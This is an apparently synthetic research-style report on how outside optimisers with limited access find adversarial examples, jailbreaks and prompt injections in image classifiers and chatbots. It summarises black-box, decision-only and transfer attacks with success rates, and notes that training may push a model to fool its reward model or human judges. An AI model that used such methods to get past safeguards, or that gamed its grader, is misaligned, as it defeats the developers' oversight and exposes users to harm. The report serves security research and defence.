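# Can a Training Process With Limited Access Find Exploitable Failures in Modern AI Systems?

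## The claim and the kinds of access it concerns

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes it from ordinary cybersecurity, which covers attacks on the platforms where those systems run. Researchers have caused image-recognition software to mislabel pictures by slightly altering the pixels, made chatbots give forbidden instructions by rewording the request, and trained an opponent that beats a superhuman Go program. Much of the early work assumed an attacker who could read every number inside the system, but real attackers usually cannot. A narrower and more practical question is whether a search or training process without access to an AI system's inner workings can still find inputs that make the system fail in ways that benefit someone.

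In March 2023, Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argued in the research agenda *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that contemporary machine-learning systems are "exploitable by default". His best guess was that every such system doing a non-trivial task is "exploitable by a moderately resourced adversary". He limited this to non-trivial tasks because a program that works through every line of play at tic-tac-toe, for example, has no weakness to find. Beyond such cases, Gleave knew of no system that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and he sorted defences into those that attackers had broken and those that nobody had yet tried hard to break.

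Gleave granted that most software has flaws too, but the effort needed to exploit them differs. A flaw that gives a stranger full control of a major operating system is out of reach for most attackers, while exploiting a machine-learning system "is often alarmingly easy". The claim is a generalisation from cases (image classifiers, language models, robot controllers, Go programs). No theorem supports it, and "moderately resourced" is not given a figure.

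### Training, gradients and adversarial examples

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the learning algorithm as the part that specifies how the model should change as more data arrives. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "spam". To train one, developers give it labelled examples and compute a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. In gradient descent, the training program repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

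In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment, such as a game or a conversation, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. This doesn't require labelled answers. For chatbots there is no formula for a good answer, so developers commonly collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward.

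Attackers can use the same gradient descent that trains a model. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini explained that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, then changes the picture slightly at each step to increase the loss. In his example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, it labels the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

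Researchers had fooled simple spam filters with doctored messages by 2004, but the modern field dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weighting until the classifier gave the label l. This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still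 51%.

That contrast explains why ordinary testing misses these failures. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every normal input, much as there are rational numbers close to every point on the number line. Random sampling would then almost never hit one, while a directed search would find one nearby. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

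An exploitable failure is a wrong or forbidden behaviour that an input can reliably trigger and that benefits whoever triggers it. Examples are a spam filter passing a fraudulent message and a chatbot giving help that its safeguards should block. An input that gets such help is called a jailbreak. Mislabelling a picture of a cat, which Carlini admitted harms nobody, does not meet this definition.

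### What the outside process can see

In this report, the target is the AI system being searched for failures. The outside optimiser is any search or training process, separate from the target, that uses feedback to improve its inputs to the target. How fast it improves them depends heavily on the feedback it receives.

With white-box access, the optimiser can read the target's weights and compute gradients, as Szegedy and colleagues did. NIST calls the assumptions behind such attacks very strong, and says that researchers study the attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. These assumptions are realistic for models whose developers publish the weights. An attacker who has the weights may not need a clever input. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies pointed out that people who can manipulate the weights can remove the guardrails, and reported much less progress in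 defending against such tampering than in protecting closed models.

Score access, which is weaker, lets the optimiser send inputs and see numerical outputs, such as a filter's 93% confidence that a message is spam. The optimiser cannot compute a gradient, but it can estimate one by making many small changes to the input and seeing how the number changes. Some language-model services return the probabilities of the words they generate, which the optimiser can use in the same way.

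With decision-only access, the optimiser sees only the final answer, such as "spam" or "not spam", "allowed" or "blocked". Unlike a score, this answer doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, so the optimiser has to learn from the points at which the answer changes. An ordinary chat window falls somewhere between score access and decision-only access, because it shows no numbers but a partly helpful reply reveals more than a flat refusal.

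An attacker can also search for failures without querying the target, by relying on transfer. Transfer occurs when an input found on one model also works on another. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box search on it, and then tries the results on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting 60,000 digit images into two halves and training separate networks on each. They then distorted test images just enough to fool a network from the first half every time. Those images caused only 5.9% errors in a network trained on the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. Enlarging the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that strength caused 2.7%.

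The literature uses conflicting names for these levels of access. In the 2023 agenda, Gleave uses "black box" for an adversary with only a general idea of how the target works, "gray box" for one that can send it queries, and "white box" for one with its weights and source code. NIST and most papers on attacks use "black box" for an adversary that can query the target but knows nothing else about it, and "gray box" for one with partial inside knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. So a "black-box attack" may involve thousands of queries or none, depending on the source.

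### Attackers, training runs and helpers

The outside optimiser is most obviously a person with a goal, such as a criminal who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack. That person chooses the target, pays for the search and knows what success looks like. A training run can also search for failures without anyone intending it. When developers train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, and some worthless answers score highly, training will tend to make the model produce more of them. The reward model is then the target, and the training run is the outside optimiser. Gleave remarks that the "adversary" in such cases may be a fairly stupid process, gradient descent.

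A training run often has better access than a criminal does. It receives a numerical score for each of a very large number of outputs, and no provider will close its account for suspicious behaviour. But it has no intent, so it finds an exploit only if trial and error happens to reach one, and training favours concealing the exploit only if concealment also earns reward.

Carlini nevertheless thinks we can learn about accidental failures from deliberate attacks, because if an adversary who is trying to cause a failure cannot do so, chance alone will not cause it either. This argument is persuasive when the failure could otherwise arise only by chance. But a training run is itself an optimiser, so a failed attack is reassuring about training only if the attacker searched at least as thoroughly as the training run will.

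Accidental exploitation was the main worry behind the 2023 agenda. Gleave distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world and talks to users, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it, such as reward models, automated testers and tools for inspecting a model's internals. A main system with good aims is not necessarily dangerous if outsiders can trick it, particularly if it can repair its own weaknesses. A flawed helper can do more serious damage because it shapes the main system. For example, training against a faulty grader may produce a highly capable model with the wrong aims. Gleave's secondary worry was that an exploitable main system, even one with good aims, might be unable to defend itself against malicious people or other AI systems.

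The danger to a helper depends on how able the main system is to exploit it and on how strongly training pushes it to do so. Gleave rated several training methods on both counts, in a table labelled subjective:

- Reinforcement learning from a reward model received a high risk rating, because fooling the grader directly raises the score that training maximises. Methods in which AI systems help people to judge work too difficult for them to judge alone received the same rating.
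- Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy human demonstrations, came out at low to medium. The only pressure is to match the examples, but performance then tops out at around the human level.
- Auditing tools also came out at low to medium, since their verdicts are not a training signal. Some pressure leaks in all the same when developers abort a run that fails an audit, change the settings and try again.

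One natural objection to the high rating for reward models is that people can check the main system's output, notice when it has found a loophole, and correct the reward model during training. Gleave accepts that this helps, but argues that the main system may find loopholes faster than human feedback can close them, or may learn to produce work that also fools the human judges.

### Four questions inside one claim

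"Exploitable by default" bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately.

One part of the claim is that exploitable failures exist. Szegedy and colleagues left little doubt that image classifiers have adversarial examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards on the chatbots of 2026. Failures are harder to count in chatbots than in image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that "harmful" output has no formal definition, that researchers often rely on another language model to judge it, and that attacks can fool the judge too. Not every failure is serious. Gleave imagines a self-driving car trained with a reward model that gives 1 point for arriving,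 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and minus 10 for crashing. A prankster could use the stickers to make the car go round in circles, but could not use this flaw to make it crash.

A white-box search cannot show whether an optimiser with limited access can find the failures that exist, since the search may depend on information that an outsider lacks. With language models, seeing the weights helps less than one might expect. Text comes in separate words and word fragments, so an attacker cannot adjust it smoothly along a gradient as with pixels. Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that human experts still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

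An attack also takes resources, which can be measured in queries, computing time, skilled labour or money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many different forbidden requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, whereas the leaderboard entries for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300. Whether an attacker counts as "moderately resourced" can therefore depend on which model they target.

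The final question is whether the optimiser can do all this unnoticed. A company that hosts a model sees every query, so it may recognise a long search. It can then block the account or fix the flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. An exploit that took weeks to find may then be of little use. In a training run, the developers who read samples of the model's output might notice an exploit, but Gleave warns that they could easily miss one that is subtle or that the model rarely uses.

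## Searching with nothing but the model's answers

An optimiser that cannot read a model's weights can still try changes to an input, record how the output responds, and learn which changes to make. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020, because a picture is easy to alter by small amounts and a wrong label is easy to recognise. Those attacks are now mostly of historical interest, but searches against language models use the same approach.

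A classifier receives a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels as 268,203 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The attacker wants to raise the score of a wrong label while keeping every number close to its original value. White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient, which shows how to adjust all the numbers at once. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate the gradient or search without it.

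### Estimating a gradient from scores

The obvious method is to measure one slope at a time. The attacker raises a single number slightly, then lowers it slightly, noting the score each time. Dividing the difference in scores by the distance between the two points gives the slope. Getting one gradient this way takes 536,406 queries for a picture of this size, and an attack needs many gradients. In *ZOO*, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues (2017) estimated slopes one coordinate at a time but used several shortcuts to avoid measuring all of them.

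Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the numbers at once, in random directions. Let f(x) be the score of the wrong label for the image x. Let u be a list of random numbers, one for each number in the image, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Let σ be a small step size. Over a short distance the score changes almost in a straight line, so

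f(x + σu) ≈ f(x) + σ(∇f · u)

f(x − σu) ≈ f(x) − σ(∇f · u)

Here ∇f is the gradient, and ∇f · u (multiply the matching entries and add them up) is the slope of the score in the direction u. Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(x) and leaves 2σ(∇f · u). Dividing by 2σ gives the slope, which is a single number, and multiplying that number by u turns it back into a direction. The attacker repeats this for n random directions and averages the results:

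g = (1/2nσ) Σ [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] u

The average approaches the true gradient for the reason that *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) gives for a closely related formula. The first entry of each term is u₁ times the slope ∇f · u. That product contains the first entry of the gradient times u₁², which averages 1, plus every other entry of the gradient times a product such as u₁u₂, which averages 0. The first entry of the average therefore approaches the first entry of the gradient, and the same holds for the other entries.

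For example, suppose the input is two numbers and the score is f = 3x₁ − x₂, so the true gradient is (3, −1). Start from (0, 0) with σ = 0.1 and u = (1, 1). The two queries return 0.2 and −0.2. Their difference is 0.4, which divided by 0.2 gives a slope of 2, and multiplying by u gives (2, 2). With u = (1, −1), the queries return 0.4 and −0.4, the slope is 4, and the term is (4, −4). The average of the two terms is (3, −1), the true gradient. The first term alone would increase x₂, which should decrease, but a step in the direction (2, 2) would still raise the score.

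Two well-chosen directions are enough to find the slopes for two numbers. With 268,203 numbers, each pair of queries mixes 268,203 slopes into one measurement, and when estimating any one slope, the others act as noise. Duchi and colleagues showed that the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k with full gradients, but √d/√k with pairs of scores, where d is the number of dimensions. Reaching the same accuracy with scores therefore takes about d times as many steps. They also proved that no other method limited to scores can do much better. Their proofs cover convex functions, which are shaped like a single bowl. The scores of neural networks are not convex, so the result is a guide to image attacks but does not guarantee how they will perform.

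In practice the attack needed far fewer queries than the theory might suggest. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 classifier on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They let each number in the picture move by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and picked the wrong label at random in advance. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. Each gradient estimate used 50 queries, so a typical attack took about 230 steps. Fifty queries are too few to estimate 268,203 slopes accurately, but the attack only needs steps that tend to raise the wrong label's score.

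The same team then limited the attacker to the top label and its score. Success fell to 93.6%, and the median rose to 49,624 queries. With only the top label, the attack still worked on 90% of 100 pictures, but the median was 2.7 million queries. To replace the missing score, the researchers sent 50 slightly altered copies of each candidate image and counted how often the classifier still gave the wrong label they wanted. Using 50 queries to estimate each score would account for most of the increase.

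At the time, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries after an initial allowance. At that price, 11,550 queries cost less than $30, and 2.7 million cost about $6,500. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned confidence scores for only some labels and published no list of its labels. They produced a picture that still looked like a group of skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

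### Random search

An attacker can also search without using the gradient. Random search makes a random change to the input and keeps it only if the score improves. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applied this to images. The attack first covers the picture with faint vertical stripes. It then recolours one randomly placed square at a time, within the permitted limit, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on.

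On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, again with a limit of 0.05, the attack fooled the classifier ResNet-50 every time, with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures. Any wrong label counted as success here, which is a much easier goal than one particular wrong label, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 11,550 queries above.

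Most of this efficiency came from altering pixels in square patches. When the researchers scattered the same number of altered pixels across the picture, the average rose from 73 queries to 339. Image classifiers of this kind process a picture through small square filters, so a square patch disturbs them more than scattered pixels do. The number of queries a search needs therefore depends on what the attacker already knows about that type of system, as well as on the feedback.

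Random search can even find failures that a white-box search misses. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the errors, a problem known as gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier hardened by adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. The training had covered small changes to every pixel, whereas the test limited the total size of the distortion. At one setting, a standard white-box attack, restarted 100 times, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while the Square Attack, which used only the model's scores, reduced it to 2.4%.

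The same defence held up much better against the kind of change that the training had covered. After 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, the classifier still labelled 88.25% of the digits correctly, compared with 88.13% under the best white-box attack known at the time. Better access would hardly have helped, because the classifier had fewer failures to find.

A later test shows how much an attack's success depends on how it is measured. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) used score-based attacks to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs. The Square Attack failed on only 13 of 150 pictures, but only about 15% of its images still fooled the classifier after ordinary JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads. A simple detector also told its images from untouched ones, scoring 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's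 own attack, designed to be less conspicuous, escaped the detector, but only about 19% of its images still worked after compression.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

With decision-only access, the attacker has no score to improve. If a classifier labels a picture correctly, it will almost certainly label a slightly altered copy correctly too, and the attacker learns nothing from the comparison. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoids this problem with the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original picture, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. The attack then makes this image look more and more like the original, without letting it receive the original's label.

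The attack moves along the decision boundary, the set of points where the classifier's answer changes. At each step, it tries a random sideways move that doesn't change the distance to the original. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original. It cancels either move if the correct label returns. The attack adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the label wrong, as expected near an almost flat boundary.

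The Boundary Attack's final distortions were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks of the time, but it needed far more queries. On ResNet-50 it used about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, while a leading white-box attack used 16,000 queries and 16,000 gradient computations. Most of the 1.2 million queries made small further reductions in the distortion. In one example, after about 10,000 queries people could clearly see a cat in a picture that the classifier still labelled a Dalmatian.

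Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. The attack worked on the examples they published, but most of these needed considerably larger distortions than attacks on the research classifiers had, and some showed slightly noticeable noise.

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it throws away every rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for the rejections. Their attack repeats three operations:

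- It finds the boundary by halving. The program blends the original picture and the misclassified one in equal parts and checks the label. If the blend is still misclassified, the boundary lies between the blend and the original, and otherwise it lies in the other half. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it 1,024-fold.
- It estimates a direction. From a point at the boundary, the program sends a batch of slightly altered copies, 100 in the first round and more later. It adds up the changes that kept the wrong label, subtracts those that restored the right one, and divides by the number of copies. The result points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the misclassified region.
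- It takes a step in that direction, and halves the step if it overshoots. Then it goes back to the first operation, moving towards the original until it meets the boundary again, usually at a closer point.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much a move changed the value being tested, as the earlier example illustrates. Suppose an input counts as misclassified when 3x₁ − x₂ is above zero, and the search is at (0, 0), on the boundary. Small moves along (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give positive values, so both answers are "yes" and the average of the two directions is (1, 0). The true direction is (3, −1). The estimate is off by about 18 degrees because the second move raised the value twice as much as the first but got the same answer. With many random directions, the error averages out. Chen and colleagues proved that the expected estimate approaches the true direction as the test moves become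 smaller.

The table compares the two attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures. It gives the median distance between each original picture and its altered version, so a lower number means a less visible change.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
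| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84 corresponds to a typical change of about half a brightness level out of 255, which nobody would notice. A distance of 36.86 corresponds to about 24 levels. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, HopSkipJump still did far worse after 25,000 queries than white-box attacks, one of which reached a distance of 0.96.

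Fewer queries also take less time. Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours and 20,000 would take 11 minutes. *ADBA* (2024) reports a newer decision-only attack that significantly outperformed four leading earlier ones on six ImageNet classifiers. The attack saves queries by working out which of two candidate directions is better without measuring either exactly.

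### Why text is harder

None of these image attacks carries over directly to a chatbot. Text is made of separate words and word fragments, so there is no small step σu to take and no slope to measure. Halving also fails, because two sentences can't be averaged into a third the way two photographs can.

Random search still works after this change because it needs only a way to alter the input and a score to compare. When a service returns word probabilities, attackers have used those as the score. Many services return only text, however. If the model refuses a forbidden request and every variation on it, all the answers are the same, and the search has no basis for preferring one failed attempt over another.

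The image attacks solved this problem by starting from a misclassified image. A chatbot will answer harmless requests, but the attacker cannot gradually turn one into a forbidden request while checking at each stage that the model still complies. The search is stuck in a region where nothing changes, with no information about where the region ends.

Attackers have often used another model to guide their search. They can search on a substitute model, or have a second language model read the target's replies and suggest rewordings, and some train a model specifically for the job. *Feedback Descent* (2025), which is about improving text in general rather than attacks, explains that written comments can help because they can suggest what to change, while a score or a preference shows only whether a change was good. But comments are approximate and sometimes contradictory, and following them isn't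 guaranteed to lead to a solution. In an attack, the second model's opinion may also not match the target's behaviour.

### Using the target's own comparisons

A search can also get the missing score from the target itself, by asking it how close an attempt comes to the goal. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) tested this idea and found that models are bad at rating a single input but much better at comparing two.

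To check the ratings, the researchers ran a score-based attack on a picture of a dog, using an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose internal scores they could read. At each step they asked the model how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the picture showed a dog. The internal score changed gradually, but the stated confidence was nearly always 0, 5 or 95, so a search guided by it would miss almost every small improvement. When they showed the model two versions and asked which was less likely to contain a dog, its choices followed the internal scores well on average. It wrongly preferred the new version only when the two were nearly tied. More often it rejected an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

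A study unconnected with attacks had also found that asking models for comparisons worked better, on average, than asking for direct ratings. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) looked for ways to tell when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. They note that GPT-4, when asked for its confidence, gave 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets. They then asked models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly, and combined many such choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, this improved a standard measure of reliability over direct ratings by a modest 3.5% on average.

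Theory also gives a reason to expect comparisons to be enough. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies searches in which each query compares two points and the answer is sometimes wrong. It proves that when scores are noisy, a search using only comparisons improves with the number of queries at the same rate as a search using the scores themselves. The answers only have to be right more often than wrong, and they may become less reliable as the two points get closer in value. The proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped function, which a search over text doesn't have. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) covers problems made up of yes-or-no choices. It proves that a fairly small number of comparisons provides enough information to identify the best combination, although computing it may be impractical. That result assumes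 that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, which isn't true of a chatbot's response to a sentence.

Zhang and colleagues used the comparisons to guide a random search. The program alters the current best input, the target compares the two versions, and the search continues from the one the target picks. They tried it on three tasks.

The first task was to make models that accept pictures misidentify what the pictures showed. The team used 57 ImageNet pictures that every target had identified correctly, with up to 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows the share of pictures on which each type of attack succeeded, for seven of the ten models. "Substitute" means the researchers made the altered picture using other models and only tested it on the target.

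| Target | Comparisons only | Substitute only | Substitute, then comparisons | Score access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | not available |
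| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | not available |

Comparisons alone usually did worse than trying pictures made on substitute models, and on these targets they did far worse than real scores. They were most useful as a second stage, where they raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4 from 31.6% to 64.9%. Each pixel could change by up to about 0.125, compared with 0.05 in the older studies, so the changes could be more visible.

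The second task was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model is processing for someone else, such as a document it has been asked to summarise. An attempt succeeded if the model carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email. Over 56 test cases and five models, success rates ranged from 23.2% to 42.1% before any search and from 55.4% to 87.5% afterwards. On this task, searching with comparisons worked roughly as well as searching with real scores. On GPT-4o, for example, it reached 75.0%, against 76.8% for a search that used word probabilities.

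The third task was jailbreaking. The researchers tested 50 harmful requests, allowed 200 queries for each, and used two other language models to judge whether the replies were harmful.

| Target | Before the search | After the search | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
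| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

These query counts are far smaller than the thousands or millions in the image attacks, but they leave out the work earlier researchers did to craft the searches' starting text by hand for particular models. When the team started from random text instead, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78% and the mean number of queries more than doubled, to 27.9. On Llama 3.1 70B the starting point made almost no difference. The paper describes success as near-perfect on all models, but it reports only 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. Since the judges were language models, some of the replies they counted as harmful may have been of little use to a criminal.

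Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack because they make better comparisons. Results from the three Qwen models support this, with the attack's success rate on pictures rising from 5.3% to 47.4% as the models get larger. The smallest always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order. The pattern is weak in other models. The attack succeeded on only one more picture out of 57 against the larger of two Llama models than against the smaller. GPT-5 mini resisted better than the older GPT-4o mini, Claude Opus 4 resisted better than Claude Haiku 3.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 3.5. The method only works if a model is capable enough to compare two inputs, but beyond that point, differences in safety training may well matter more than capability.

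A target can also refuse to compare, as GPT-4o mini consistently did during jailbreak attempts, which again left the search with no signal. It isn't among the six jailbreak targets above, so those success rates describe only models that were willing to make the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such requests more widely and watching for long runs of similar queries. Wider refusals would also affect honest users, who may have good reasons to ask a model which of two texts is riskier. An attacker could still look for the missing signal in a different model that cannot refuse because the attacker controls it.

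## Finding failures on a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker does the whole search on a substitute model, which they can test as often as their hardware allows. The target's owner sees only a few finished attacks, not the failed attempts.

The method depends on how often two models share a failure. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Failures also transfer outside image recognition. A strategy trained against one Go program has beaten others, and small models trained as attackers have found prompts that work on larger language models.

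### Imitating a hosted classifier

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can build a substitute without the target's training data. They attacked services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that automatically trained classifiers on customers' uploaded data. The researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits, let each service train a model they could not inspect, and from then on used only the labels it returned. The targets were therefore simple digit classifiers, with accuracies of 92% to 95%. Ilyas and colleagues, who later attacked Google's ready-made Cloud Vision system, point out that Papernot's team had attacked a different Google service.

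To build the substitute, the attacker collects about 100 digit images, has the target label them and trains a small network on the labels. That is too few examples, and random noise proved useless as extra training data. The attacker therefore makes a new image from each existing one by shifting every pixel by 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that most changes the substitute's output. The attacker then has the target label the new images and trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

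The attack worked well even though the substitutes classified digits poorly. One that began with 150 standard digits reached only 81.20% accuracy, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images made with it. Another began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It reached 67.00% accuracy, and MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the images made with it. With 800 queries and an even simpler type of substitute, the attack made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%. These rates cover 10,000 altered test images and include the few that the services would have misclassified anyway. The alterations were large, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, compared with 0.05 in the later attacks on photographs, although people could still read the digits.

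Papernot and colleagues also tested the attack on digit classifiers hardened by adversarial training. When the training had covered changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, a white-box attack with changes of 0.3 fooled the target on 10.12% of images, while images made on an undefended substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The white-box attack did worse because of gradient masking, whereas the undefended substitute still had a useful gradient. When the training covered changes of up to 0.3, the substitute's images succeeded only 1.31% of the time and the white-box attack 0.91%, because the training had removed most of the failures.

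### Any error or a chosen one

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers photographs, a harder case than digits, using 100 ImageNet pictures and five well-known networks. The researchers altered the pictures using one network, or four together, and tested them on a network left out of the search. The table shows how often the left-out network gave any wrong label, and how often it gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

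| Target | Any wrong label, one substitute | Any wrong label, four substitutes | Chosen label, one substitute | Chosen label, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Changes found on one substitute often caused errors in other networks but almost never produced the chosen label. To find out why, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph by different amounts in two directions and recorded the label each of five networks gave at every point. The region where a network still gave the correct label had a similar outline in all five, so a change large enough to make one network wrong usually made the others wrong too. Far outside that region, the networks disagreed about the label. Across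 all the points, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so most chosen labels never appeared. A search on four networks at once has to find a change that leads to the same label in all of them, and such a change is more likely to work on a fifth.

Transfer also required visible changes. The pictures made on a single substitute differed from the originals by about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Pictures altered by fewer than 2 levels fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

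The team then sent pictures to Clarifai, whose answers it had not used in the search. Of the pictures made on four networks to produce a chosen label, 76% received labels unrelated to their real content and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. For pictures made on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged these matches by eye. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a larger test on four commercial vision platforms, tried 180 combinations of settings and found that transfer attacks did poorly on average, although an attacker could design them to succeed at a steady rate.

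Jailbreaking a language model is closer to causing an error the attacker has chosen than to causing an arbitrary one, because the attacker has no use for a garbled or irrelevant reply.

### Why models share failures

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that models share failures because they learn the same fragile patterns. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use them, and a small change to the picture can make them indicate the wrong label. Classifiers trained separately on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that fools one tends to fool the others.

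To show that these patterns carry real information, the researchers altered pictures until a standard classifier mislabelled them, then recorded the wrong labels as correct. For example, a dog altered to be classified as a cat was labelled a cat in the new training set. In one test, they picked the wrong labels at random and trained a new classifier only on these pictures. It still labelled 63.3% of ordinary pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The researchers also trained five kinds of network on pictures mislabelled in this way. Transferred adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these pictures.

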